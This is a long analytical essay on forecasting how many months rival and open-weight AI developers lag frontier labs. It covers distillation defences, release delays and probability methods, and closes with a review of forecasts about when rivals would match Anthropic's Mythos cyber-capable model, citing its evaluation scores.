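Both companies measured their own defences. Anthropic's figure is for reasoning extracted from its own service, so it doesn't cover visible answers and actions, or anything distillers take from other companies. A 90 per cent fall in data also doesn't mean a 90 per cent fall in their training value, because the first million examples probably improve a model more than the tenth million. The Chinese companies also still have whatever they collected before.

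The evidence that better safeguards slow rivals comes from anonymous sources. One told Reuters that the safeguards had contributed to GLM-5.5's delay, and another that they had slowed Moonshot's development. Moonshot has reportedly moved to copying Google's and Meta's models, which suggests that when one or two companies protect their models, rivals mostly copy other companies instead, at least while those companies have comparable models and weaker protection.

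Distillers also have other options. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of which sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved dramatically when trained on these reconstructions. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

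If the defences hold, Chinese models should start to fall further behind in mathematics and science before they do in programming, where the visible actions are enough to learn from. A lag that grew equally in every field would suggest that chips were the cause. GLM-5.5's delay has been blamed on both the defences and chips, so a forecaster who adds separate months for each may count the same delay twice.

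### Ideas

Rivals can also learn from a leader without using its model. They read its papers, hire its staff and learn from its announcements that a result is possible. In a history of GPT-3, Cottier treats this last kind of knowledge as decisive for Google and DeepMind, which already had everything else they needed.

Rivals may know what approach the leader is pursuing well before it has a product. SemiAnalysis recalls two public signs of OpenAI's work on reasoning models before it released o1-preview in September 2024: a research paper on rewarding a model for each correct step, and the hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for programs that play poker. By the middle of that year, every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. DeepSeek thus already had research to build on in September, which makes the 130 days from o1-preview to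 R1 less surprising.

SemiAnalysis sees a repeating cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a research advance, and then the others work out what it did and catch up. It divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that, with each new era, open models matched the first leading model in about half the time it took in the era before. They took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 in the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools.

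Three eras are very few for a trend, and the result depends on which model starts each one. SemiAnalysis also tested GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on its benchmarks, and an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2. By that measure, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third. There is better evidence for the cycle than for the halving of the lag. The cycle suggests that a forecaster should allow more time for a capability that depends on an unexplained new method than for one that comes from doing more of what other developers already do.

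Leaders can also adopt ideas from followers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes two architectural changes that Moonshot had published. One reduces the memory and computation needed for long texts, and the other lets each layer of the model use earlier layers selectively. Moonshot says that these and other improvements made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. It then released the weights, a technical report and some of its software, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Any US laboratory can use the same ideas with far more chips, so a published improvement shortens the lag only until the leaders adopt it.

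No comparable estimates in months exist for the movement of people and private knowledge. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists researchers who return to China, espionage and purchased training environments among the capabilities that China gets from the United States. A training environment is a set of practice tasks with automatic rewards. ChinaTalk explains that leading laboratories pay high prices for the newest environments, which the sellers later offer more widely for much less. An otherwise identical laboratory that waited a few months could get the same training for a fraction of the cost.

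#### Do developers improve most where they lag?

Public rankings also show developers where they are weakest. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines whether companies then improve most in those areas. It uses data from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce a score in each category, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, and the analysis focuses on eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

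For 12 developers with enough releases, they compared each new model's improvement in a category with how far the developer had been behind the best rival there. In simplified form, their equation is:

improvement = developer's usual improvement in the category + general improvement in the category that quarter + 0.48 × gap to the best rival

A developer whose gap was ten points larger tended to improve by 4.8 points more with its next release. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. It remained after the researchers adjusted for each model's overall strength, and was strongest among the weaker models. Some of it could be chance, because an unusually bad score tends to be followed by a better one, but the researchers' checks suggest that chance does not explain all of it.

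Since the equation allows for each developer's usual improvement in each category, the 0.48 describes what happens when a gap is larger than normal for that developer. It does not mean that a rival closes half of its gap with every release. A company can correct an unusual weakness and still stay behind by its usual distance. Raman and colleagues found that some strengths and weaknesses last. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were on the same side of average in every quarter.

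Over the same period, from July 2024 to September 2026, the gap in points between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66 per cent. The lag in months may not have fallen by as much. The study does not claim that the rankings caused the convergence.

The result supports a modest adjustment to forecasts. When a rival is much further behind in one field than in others, it will probably improve faster in that field than it does on average, provided that it can see the weakness and cares about it. The evidence is weaker for capabilities such as intrusion into company networks, because LM Arena voters judge answers in a conversation and developers have other reasons to avoid competing on attack capabilities.

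### Unreleased models

A lag counted from release dates ignores the time each developer had its model before releasing it. To estimate the lag between the two developers' private frontiers, we have to add the leader's delay and subtract the rival's:

private lag = release lag + leader's delay − rival's delay

OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training before releasing it, according to SemiAnalysis. Llama 3.1 405B came out about 16 months after GPT-4's release, or about 23 months after GPT-4 finished training. If Meta held its own model for two months after training, the two models finished training about 21 months apart.

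For Mythos, SemiAnalysis assumes that training ended in mid-February 2026 and counts 114 days from then until Anthropic released the related Claude Fable 5 to the public. It compares this gap with GPT-4's to answer the objection that open models only seem to be catching up faster because leading companies now spend longer on safety tests. Two models, one with an assumed date, are weak evidence for or against this objection.

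ChinaTalk adds two months, its author's personal estimate, to Epoch AI's seven-month average lag for China because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while there is evidence that Chinese developers release theirs quickly. The resulting nine-month figure does not corroborate the nine months in Tom's Hardware, which was a guess about the effect of future restrictions.

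To predict when a second company will have the capability, forecasters need the private lag, so they have to guess two delays that companies rarely disclose. A rival may have a better model than outsiders know, as DeepMind did for a year with Gopher. Only the rival's release matters for predicting when the public can download an equal model.

Delaying a model's release can change how soon a rival catches up. Suppose a leader holds a new model for six months longer than planned. A rival that learns entirely from released models would also finish six months later, so the release lag would stay the same and the private lag would grow by six months. A rival that learns nothing from released models would finish on its original date, so the release lag would shrink by six months even though the rival's abilities had not changed. Real rivals are somewhere between these two cases. A shorter release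 lag is therefore poor evidence that rivals have sped up when leaders have started holding models back for longer.

### Restraint

A rival may be able to match a capability but choose not to. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and practice environments while keeping general programming skills. According to The Indian Express, the company does not want to publish weights that would push AI hacking abilities beyond the current frontier.

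In Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the measures, so it failed twice as often. Moonshot has not published the test, and nobody outside the company has verified the results. The difference can't be converted into months of lag without a leading closed model's score on the same test.

Even at face value, the filtering had only a partial effect, since the filtered model still did better than its predecessor. The predecessor was also far from the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the same simulated company network as UK AISI's study of open-weight models. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.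 Moonshot did not filter K3 in this way, as far as it has said, so restraint is unlikely to explain most of the lag in hacking.

Moonshot may have been responding to proposed regulation as well as being cautious. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment. If it becomes law, other Chinese developers may filter their open-weight models too, and these publicly available models could fall further behind in hacking while their general abilities keep up. The developers could still use unfiltered versions privately, and Moonshot says it already has one.

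Restraint delays parity only if every capable rival holds back. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. A forecast about Moonshot should therefore allow for its decision to filter, but a forecast about open-weight models in general should start from the developer least inclined to hold back. The general forecast should also allow for the chance that someone downloads a filtered model and trains the missing skill back into it.

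## Turning a lag into a dated probability

Suppose that a leading developer shows a new capability on 1 January 2027, and a security team wants to know how likely a rival is to match it by 1 July. Even if the team knows that past lags averaged seven months, it also needs to know how much they varied and whether the next one will resemble them. A forecaster can estimate the probability from past lags, the rival's computing power, the number of rivals or a trend, and each method has different inputs and sources of error.

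### Past lags as a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Here, each case is a level that a leader has reached, and the forecaster needs to know how long it took for a rival to match it. That can be much longer than a published average. GPT-5's score went unmatched for 8.4 months, although Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag in early 2026 at four months.

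For example, we can use seven months as the median lag for open-weight models on general capability, because it is halfway between the lags that Ihle (2026) found on public and on private benchmarks. We assume a 10 per cent chance that a match takes less than 3.5 months and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 14. These numbers are a judgement, and someone else could defend a median of six or nine months.

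A lognormal distribution fits this description. It is a bell curve over the logarithm of the waiting time, so half the median and twice the median are equally far from the middle. It rules out negative waits and allows a few very long ones.

chance of a match within t months = Φ(ln(t / 7) / 0.541)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, which any spreadsheet can calculate. The spread, 0.541, is ln 2 divided by 1.28, because the 90th percentile has to be double the median and lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve. For 12 months, ln(12/7) / 0.541 is almost 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 84 per cent.

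| Match by | Months elapsed | Chance as seen on 1 January 2027 | Chance if there is still no match on 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | 3 | 6% | – |
| 1 July 2027 | 6 | 39% | – |
| 1 October 2027 | 9 | 68% | 48% |
| 1 January 2028 | 12 | 84% | 74% |
| 1 July 2028 | 18 | 96% | 93% |

The curve is roughly consistent with the longer waits on record. It gives a 6 per cent chance of a wait longer than the 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. It gives a 20 per cent chance of a wait longer than 11 months, which is how long the o1 generation had gone unmatched in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

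The last column of the table shows how to update the forecast as time passes. If F(t) is the original chance of a match within t months, and s months have gone by without one, then:

updated chance = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

If no match has occurred by 1 July, the forecaster removes the 39 per cent probability assigned to earlier dates and rescales the remaining 61 per cent. The chance of a match by the following January is then (84 − 39) / 61, or 74 per cent. The median date moves from the start of August to early October.

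The median remaining wait falls from seven months at the start to 3.2 months after six months without a match. It then levels off at about three months, both at nine months and at 12, so the calculation does not support treating a match as "due" once the average lag has passed.

The main weakness of a base rate is that the next capability may be unlike earlier ones, and a long wait is itself evidence of this. Suppose the forecaster had allowed a 20 per cent chance that the capability depends on an unpublished method, in which case the median wait would be 21 months instead of seven. A year without a match has an 85 per cent chance of happening in the slow case and only 16 per cent in the ordinary one. After such a year, the chance that this is the slow case has risen to:

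(0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.16) = 57 per cent

The chance of a match within the next three months is then 29 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the ordinary case alone.

The lag also has to come from the kind of rival being forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, found that the ten best models, from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's original scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so these models were within four or five months of one another. A seven-month median would be too long for a forecast about the leading closed laboratories.

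### Effective compute

A forecaster who doubts that the past will repeat itself can start from the rival's computing power instead. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so a developer whose methods become twice as efficient can train an equally good model with half the computation. Suppose that a rival has 1/R of the effective compute the leader used to reach some capability. If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it has g^t times as much after t years, and it matches the leader when g^t equals R:

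time to match in years = ln R / ln g

A rival with a tenth of the leader's effective compute and threefold growth a year needs ln(10) / ln(3) = 2.30 / 1.10, or 2.1 years, to match the capability. If the rival's hardware stays the same, g is the rate at which methods improve, and researchers disagree widely about that rate.

#### How fast methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They fitted an equation that relates a model's error to its size, its training data and its date, and used the effect of the date to measure gains in efficiency. The computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months (95 per cent range 5 to 14 months), so it fell by a factor of nearly 3 a year. Their data cover only pretraining.

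Ho and colleagues (2025) used capability scores from many benchmarks. They first looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same recipe at different sizes, to see how much capability comes from computation alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time computation was multiplied by e (about 2.7). Among leading models, capability rose by a further 0.297 units a year that extra computation could not explain. Computation would have to grow by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, each year to produce the same gain.

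This estimate depends heavily on which model family is used to set the exchange rate. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20. The full range is 1 to 50, and at a factor of 1 the rival would never catch up.

The highest rates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) directly measures how quickly the training computation needed to reach an existing capability level falls. For every five points on the Artificial Analysis index, its author listed the models that had reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The computation falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 when the lines are averaged and weighted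 by the author's confidence in each.

| Growth in efficiency a year (g) | Source | Time to match from a tenth of the leader's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months |

#### Why the rates disagree

The estimates disagree partly about what to measure. A leader has to discover better methods, while a rival can copy them, train on the leader's outputs (distillation) and work towards a result it knows is possible. The 2024 estimate excludes post-training, where much of this copying happens. MIRI's includes it, so its catch-up rate is closer to what a time-to-parity forecast needs. That rate already reflects distillation, so a forecaster who expects defences against distillation to hold should choose a lower g, without also adding months for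 the defences.

The rest of the disagreement is about data quality. MIRI's individual lines range from a factor of 2 to almost 30,000 a year, and the lowest is based on two models released five weeks apart. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew the claim.

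Other objections in that discussion still stand. Newer models may be better tuned to benchmarks. Reasoning models also shift some computation from training to use, so a fall in training computation can overstate the fall in the total computation a capability requires. Even so, the reader predicted that the computation needed to equal DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, and the author thought this quite likely. Both considered a 3-fold annual fall too low an estimate for catching up.

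Several estimates support lower rates, though less strongly than it seems, because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 2024 result with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 a year and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling prices of open models. Those prices, for example, also reflect the cost of running a model.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from Epoch AI, argues that much of the measured gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. In one early case, distillation produced a smaller model with 97 per cent of the original's abilities for 3 per cent of its computing budget. The Epoch author's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. MIRI's author, after allowing for other evidence, expects 20, with a range of 2 to 200. A central value of 10 to 20 is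 easier to defend than 3 or 60.

A smaller rival may also gain less than the average. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements help more the more computation a developer uses. At a very small scale, about 10^15 operations, all the innovations tested together cut the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an older type of network. Epoch AI reports that the factor would exceed 20,000 at 10^23 operations, although the experiments stopped five orders of magnitude below that. If the pattern holds for current models, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computation has a lower g than the leader.

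#### A fixed budget and a moving leader

Hardware also gets cheaper, so a rival with a fixed budget catches up sooner than one with fixed hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines cheaper hardware and better methods into one measure, performance per dollar. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplying this by 3 for better methods gives 4.2, so a rival that starts with a tenth of the leader's effective compute matches the capability in 1.6 years instead of 2.1.

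Two of their examples allow a rough check. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years earlier, which implies a factor of about 3.2 a year. Both rates are close to the lower estimates, but the examples predate the widespread use of reasoning models and of distillation from strong models.

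Pilz and colleagues also explain why parity on one capability does not end the leader's advantage. Greater efficiency has an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of capability, and a performance effect, which lets every developer reach a higher level for the same money. The efficiency gains that bring a rival up to last year's frontier therefore also help the leader advance.

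If the leader also spends more each year, later capabilities take longer to match. Suppose that methods improve sixfold a year, the rival's hardware stays fixed and the leader's hardware doubles each year. A capability that the leader reaches today with 10 times the rival's effective compute takes the rival 15 months to match. One that the leader reaches a year from now, with 20 times the rival's effective compute at that point, takes 20 months.

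The formula also assumes that everyone benefits from new methods, but leading developers increasingly keep theirs private. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A rival that has to rediscover unpublished methods improves more slowly than the field as a whole.

#### When the gap closes on one measure and widens on another

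A rival that grows more slowly than the leader can still seem to catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader that increases its spending exponentially with a developer on a fixed budget, when both benefit from better methods and cheaper hardware. The paper proves that the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, because both developers approach the same limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap can last or grow for ever. It closes only if the measure rises extremely slowly with computation, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation.

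The length of task that a model can complete shows the difference. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and a model fails at each one with probability ε. The model completes half of all tasks that have about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles the task length, however small the error already is. On short tasks the same improvement soon becomes invisible. Here is an example with invented error rates:

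| | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2027: errors per step** | 0.5% | 1% | |
| Success on a ten-step task | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 points |
| Steps in a task completed half the time | 138 | 69 | 69 steps |
| **2029: errors per step** | 0.05% | 0.2% | |
| Success on a ten-step task | 99.5% | 98.0% | 1.5 points |
| Steps in a task completed half the time | 1,386 | 346 | 1,040 steps |

A forecast that defined parity as "within two points of the leader on ten-step tasks" would come true in 2029, while one that defined it as half the leader's task length would be false that year, although it had been true in 2027. Both measures are valid, and Fogelson and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what the user values. An engineer who checks a model's work every few hours mainly needs it to succeed at tasks of that length, while one who wants to delegate whole projects benefits from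 every increase in task length.

A bounded measure is often appropriate for a danger that appears once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as reliably reproducing a known software flaw. A developer with a fixed budget will eventually cross that threshold too, as long as some progress continues to reach every developer. This can take a long time, and the gap on a bounded measure usually widens before it narrows.

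#### From a rate to a probability

Because g is uncertain, we can use the formula to estimate the probability of a match by a given date. A rival with a tenth of the leader's effective compute needs g to be at least 10 to match the leader within a year. Epoch AI's best guess for g is 10, so if we treat that as a median, the chance is 50 per cent. The ends of Epoch AI's 80 per cent range give a 10 per cent chance of a match within seven months and a 90 per cent chance within 3.3 years.

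This range is much wider than the one from past lags, even though it treats R as known, and in practice R is often a guess too. If leading US laboratories have 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, as ChinaTalk estimates, g would have to be about 116 to produce the observed lag of seven months. More probably, total computing power is a poor measure of how much each side used on comparable models, or distillation helped more than a general efficiency rate suggests. The method is most useful when the forecaster knows how much computation the leader used and how much a particular rival can buy. Otherwise, it is better for checking a base rate than for replacing it.

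### The first of several rivals

Both methods so far treat the rival as a single developer or group. If a forecaster has separate estimates for several companies, the expected date for the first of them to succeed can be much earlier than the estimate for any one company.

The simplest calculation uses an exponential distribution, which gives a rival the same chance of success in every month that it has not yet succeeded. A rival with a median of 12 months has a chance of 2^(−t/12) of still being unsuccessful after t months. For four independent rivals, the chance that all of them are still unsuccessful is that number multiplied by itself four times:

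2^(−t/12) × 2^(−t/12) × 2^(−t/12) × 2^(−t/12) = 2^(−t/3)

The median time to the first match is three months, although no single rival has a median below 12 months. The chance that at least one rival matches the capability within six months is 75 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for one rival alone.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the four rivals all depend on the same thing, such as access to the leader's outputs or the same chips, they may succeed at almost the same time. The US chip rule of November 2026, for example, could delay several Chinese developers together. With perfect correlation, all four rivals match the leader at once, at a median of 12 months. A forecaster who thinks complete independence and perfect correlation are equally likely gets a median of 5.6 months for the first match.

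The shape of the distribution matters as much as the correlation. With an exponential distribution, there is a 21 per cent chance that at least one of the four independent rivals will match the capability in the first month, which is hardly plausible if they have to train a new model. If each rival instead has a lognormal distribution with the same median of 12 months and the same spread as in the base-rate example, very early matches are rare, and the median time to the first match rises from three months to seven.

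The exponential version gives absurd results when it includes more rivals. If 24 independent Chinese laboratories each had a median of 12 months, the median time to the first match would be about two weeks. Most laboratories are not serious candidates, and the serious ones differ in strength. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points in November 2026. The next best models, from Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had 35, 33 and 32.

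Under the exponential assumption, the median time to the first match by independent rivals of unequal strength is one divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their medians. Medians of 6, 12, 24 and 24 months again give three months. If the rivals all speed up and slow down together, the first match comes from the strongest rival, at a median of six months. In that case, forecasters should spend most of their time estimating the strongest rival's date.

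This method can also lead to double counting. A lag for "the best open-weight model" already reflects whichever developer came first, so the seven-month base rate doesn't need to be reduced further for the number of open-weight developers. The method is appropriate only when each starting estimate is about one named company.

### Extending a shrinking lag

It seems natural to assume that a shrinking lag will keep shrinking. In July 2026, after UK AISI reported that a lag had shortened from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, the technology executive Srinivas Padmanabhuni told NDTV that "soon there won't be a gap at all".

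The Doubleword post that found a flat average lag across 18 measures also projected a date for parity on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the lag of open-weight models since the summer of 2024, when it began to shrink, and extended the line forward. It reached zero on 3 December 2026, about six months after he wrote.

On that day the best open-weight model was still behind. According to scores reported by HeadTopics, it matched what a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Those scores come from the Progress Index, not the index Dborin used, but K3.1 Pro had also trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on his index in October. Dborin did not take the date seriously. He joked that readers should cash in their pensions, then concluded that one could predict either parity by Christmas or a constant five-month lag, depending on the test.

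The line failed partly because it was straight, which nothing in the data required. A straight line that slopes down eventually falls below zero, which here would mean that open-weight models lead. The website Citizen Hacker provides a simple example, although its result deserves little weight because the site is anonymous and Epoch AI now rates the benchmark it uses, SWE-bench Verified, as flawed. The site measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each of seven scores between 49 and 94 per cent. Its trend fell from 440 days to 106 in about two years.

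A straight line through those two numbers falls by 14 days a month and reaches zero in less than eight months. If the lag instead shrinks by a constant proportion, it halves about every 12 months, so it would be about 66 days after the same eight months and would never reach zero. Both curves fit the two numbers, so we cannot choose between them from the data. A proportional decline is usually the safer assumption for a quantity that cannot easily go below zero.

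An average lag of zero would also require open-weight developers to match every new frontier model on the day it appeared. By Epoch AI's count, Llama 3.1 405B brought the lag to zero in 2024, but only for seven weeks.

The choice of starting point can also create a trend. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb's lags fall from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, the longest lag on record, to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Measured from DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, at 2.2 months, the lag appears to be growing.

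Leaving out unmatched levels, which makes an average lag too short, can also create a false trend. Suppose rivals take either four or 12 months to match a level, with equal probability. They have matched every level that the leader reached more than a year ago, and the average lag for those levels is eight months. Of the levels that the leader reached four to 12 months ago, they have matched only those that took four months, so the average is four. The lag appears to have halved, although rivals are no faster. The forecaster can avoid this by using survival analysis, which keeps unmatched levels in the data, or by leaving out every level that the leader reached in the past year, whether or not it has been matched.

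Fitting separate trends to the leader and the rival avoids some of these problems, but the result is very sensitive to small errors. In the trends Mozilla fitted to task lengths, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the lag shrinks by 1.6 months each time the task length doubles. The lag is 4.4 months on ten-hour tasks, so open-weight models would catch up after the closed frontier doubled another 2.75 times, to tasks of 67 hours. Counting from September 2026, that would happen in December 2027, although Mozilla did not make this forecast. If the true doubling time for open-weight models were 4.5 months instead of 3.9, the date would move to September 2028.

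A trend can break even if it fits past data well. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast of the frontier made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. They also tested on simulated data whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration. It usually detected a doubling in speed within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations with no acceleration. A forecaster who relies only on trend data to detect a break will therefore often be late or mistaken, and should also watch the causes of the lag, such as chip supply and access to the leader's outputs.

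A shrinking lag can still justify a shorter median for the next case, especially if several tests show the same decline and its cause is likely to continue. But it rarely justifies projecting the decline for longer than the period in which it was observed.

### Arriving at one number

Suppose that the forecaster has to give a single probability that an open-weight model will match the new capability by 1 January 2028. Past lags give 84 per cent. The effective-compute formula gives 50 per cent for a rival with a tenth of the leader's effective compute. Past lags deserve more weight, because they come from actual matches, and because the formula's inputs are so uncertain. If the forecaster gives them twice as much, the result is:

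(2 × 84 + 1 × 50) / 3 = 73 per cent

The weights are a judgement, and the two inputs overlap, since past lags already reflect the rivals' shortage of computing power. The forecaster should therefore check how much the combined probability depends on each choice. Equal weights would give 67 per cent. A trend towards shorter lags might justify a median of six months instead of seven, which would raise the base-rate figure from 84 to 90 per cent and the combined figure to 77. New limits on chips might justify a median of nine months, which would lower the two figures to 70 and 63 per cent. A forecast of "about 70 per cent, and probably between 60 and 80" describes this evidence better than 73 per cent.

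## The Mythos forecasts of 2026 and what happened

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic feared attackers would misuse it. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, the model reproduced flaws and showed that they were exploitable on the first attempt in 83.1 per cent of cases. Anthropic gave its partners access so that they could repair their software first. How much time they had depended on how soon another developer would match the model, and by the end of June four prominent people had given numerical estimates of how long that would take.

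### The four forecasts

Logan Graham of Anthropic gave his estimate in the same Axios article. That day Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, gave an estimate for open-weight models in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* reports what Dario Amodei said about Chinese models at an Anthropic event for the financial industry. In June Axios reported David Sacks's view of the US lead.

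| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Wording | Rival | Capability | Window opens | Window closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham | 7 April | "as soon as six months or as far out as 18" | other AI companies | "powers similar to the Mythos Preview" | 7 October 2026 | 7 October 2027 |
| Stamos | 7 April | "something like six months" | open-weight models | "bug finding" | about 7 October 2026 | about 7 October 2026 |
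| Amodei | 5 May | "six to 12 months" | Chinese models | equal to Mythos | 5 November 2026 | 5 May 2027 |
| Sacks | June | "a six- to nine-month lead on China" | China | AI in general | December 2026 | March 2027 |

The words in Graham's and Sacks's rows are Axios's paraphrases, so the originals may have included qualifications. None of the four gave a probability.

Some of the dates also depend on interpretation. Amodei said that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind Anthropic's, "so I think we have roughly that amount of time". Mythos was already four weeks old when he spoke, so if Chinese developers trailed by six to 12 months, they would match it between 7 October 2026 and 7 April 2027. The dates in the table instead run from the day of his speech, which is probably how his audience counted. PYMNTS left the upper end of his range out of its headline and gave companies only six months.

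Sacks's row shows when China would match the US frontier of June if the lead stayed the same.

### OpenAI: 16 days or three months

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement and more than five months before Graham's forecast window began. Whether GPT-5.5 counts as a match depends partly on which version of Mythos Preview we compare it with.

UK AISI first tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, and that it succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 completed the network in 2 of 10 runs in UK AISI's first report, according to The Decoder, and in 3 of 10 in a later one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Mythos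 Preview on expert-level tasks.

UK AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using this newer version since 7 April.

| | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, partners' version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, runs completed | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
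| Cooling Tower, a second simulated network | none | 3 of 10 | none |
| Expert-level tasks | 68.6% | – | 71.4% |
| Epoch AI's cyber index (90% range) | close to GPT-5.5 | 7 months ahead of trend (3–13) | 2–3 months ahead of trend (1–5) |

Ten runs each are too few to separate the models reliably. If two equally good models completed nine of 20 runs between them, chance alone would produce a split of six to three or wider 37 per cent of the time. The three-point difference on expert-level tasks also means little, because UK AISI's first report gave the early version of Mythos Preview a score of 73 per cent.

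Epoch AI's index is better evidence because it combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI fitted a straight trend line to the index since early 2025 and measured how far above it the new models were. On that trend, AI models would have reached GPT-5.5's level in early July 2026 and Mythos Preview's in early November. The two models were therefore about four months apart at the trend's pace, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller.

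Epoch AI says many people saw no difference because some had results only for the early version and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. UK AISI's six longest narrow tasks had the second problem. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once UK AISI removed the token limit.

There is a stronger case that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched Mythos Preview. In July it had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June and described it as modestly better than Mythos Preview at developing exploits, so a model that beat it was probably at least as good as Mythos Preview. But the result comes from one simulated network, and the lead may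 have been small, since UK AISI and CAISI reported that the most capable public models completed the network in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

Axios reported in June that OpenAI's specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, but did not say who ran the tests.

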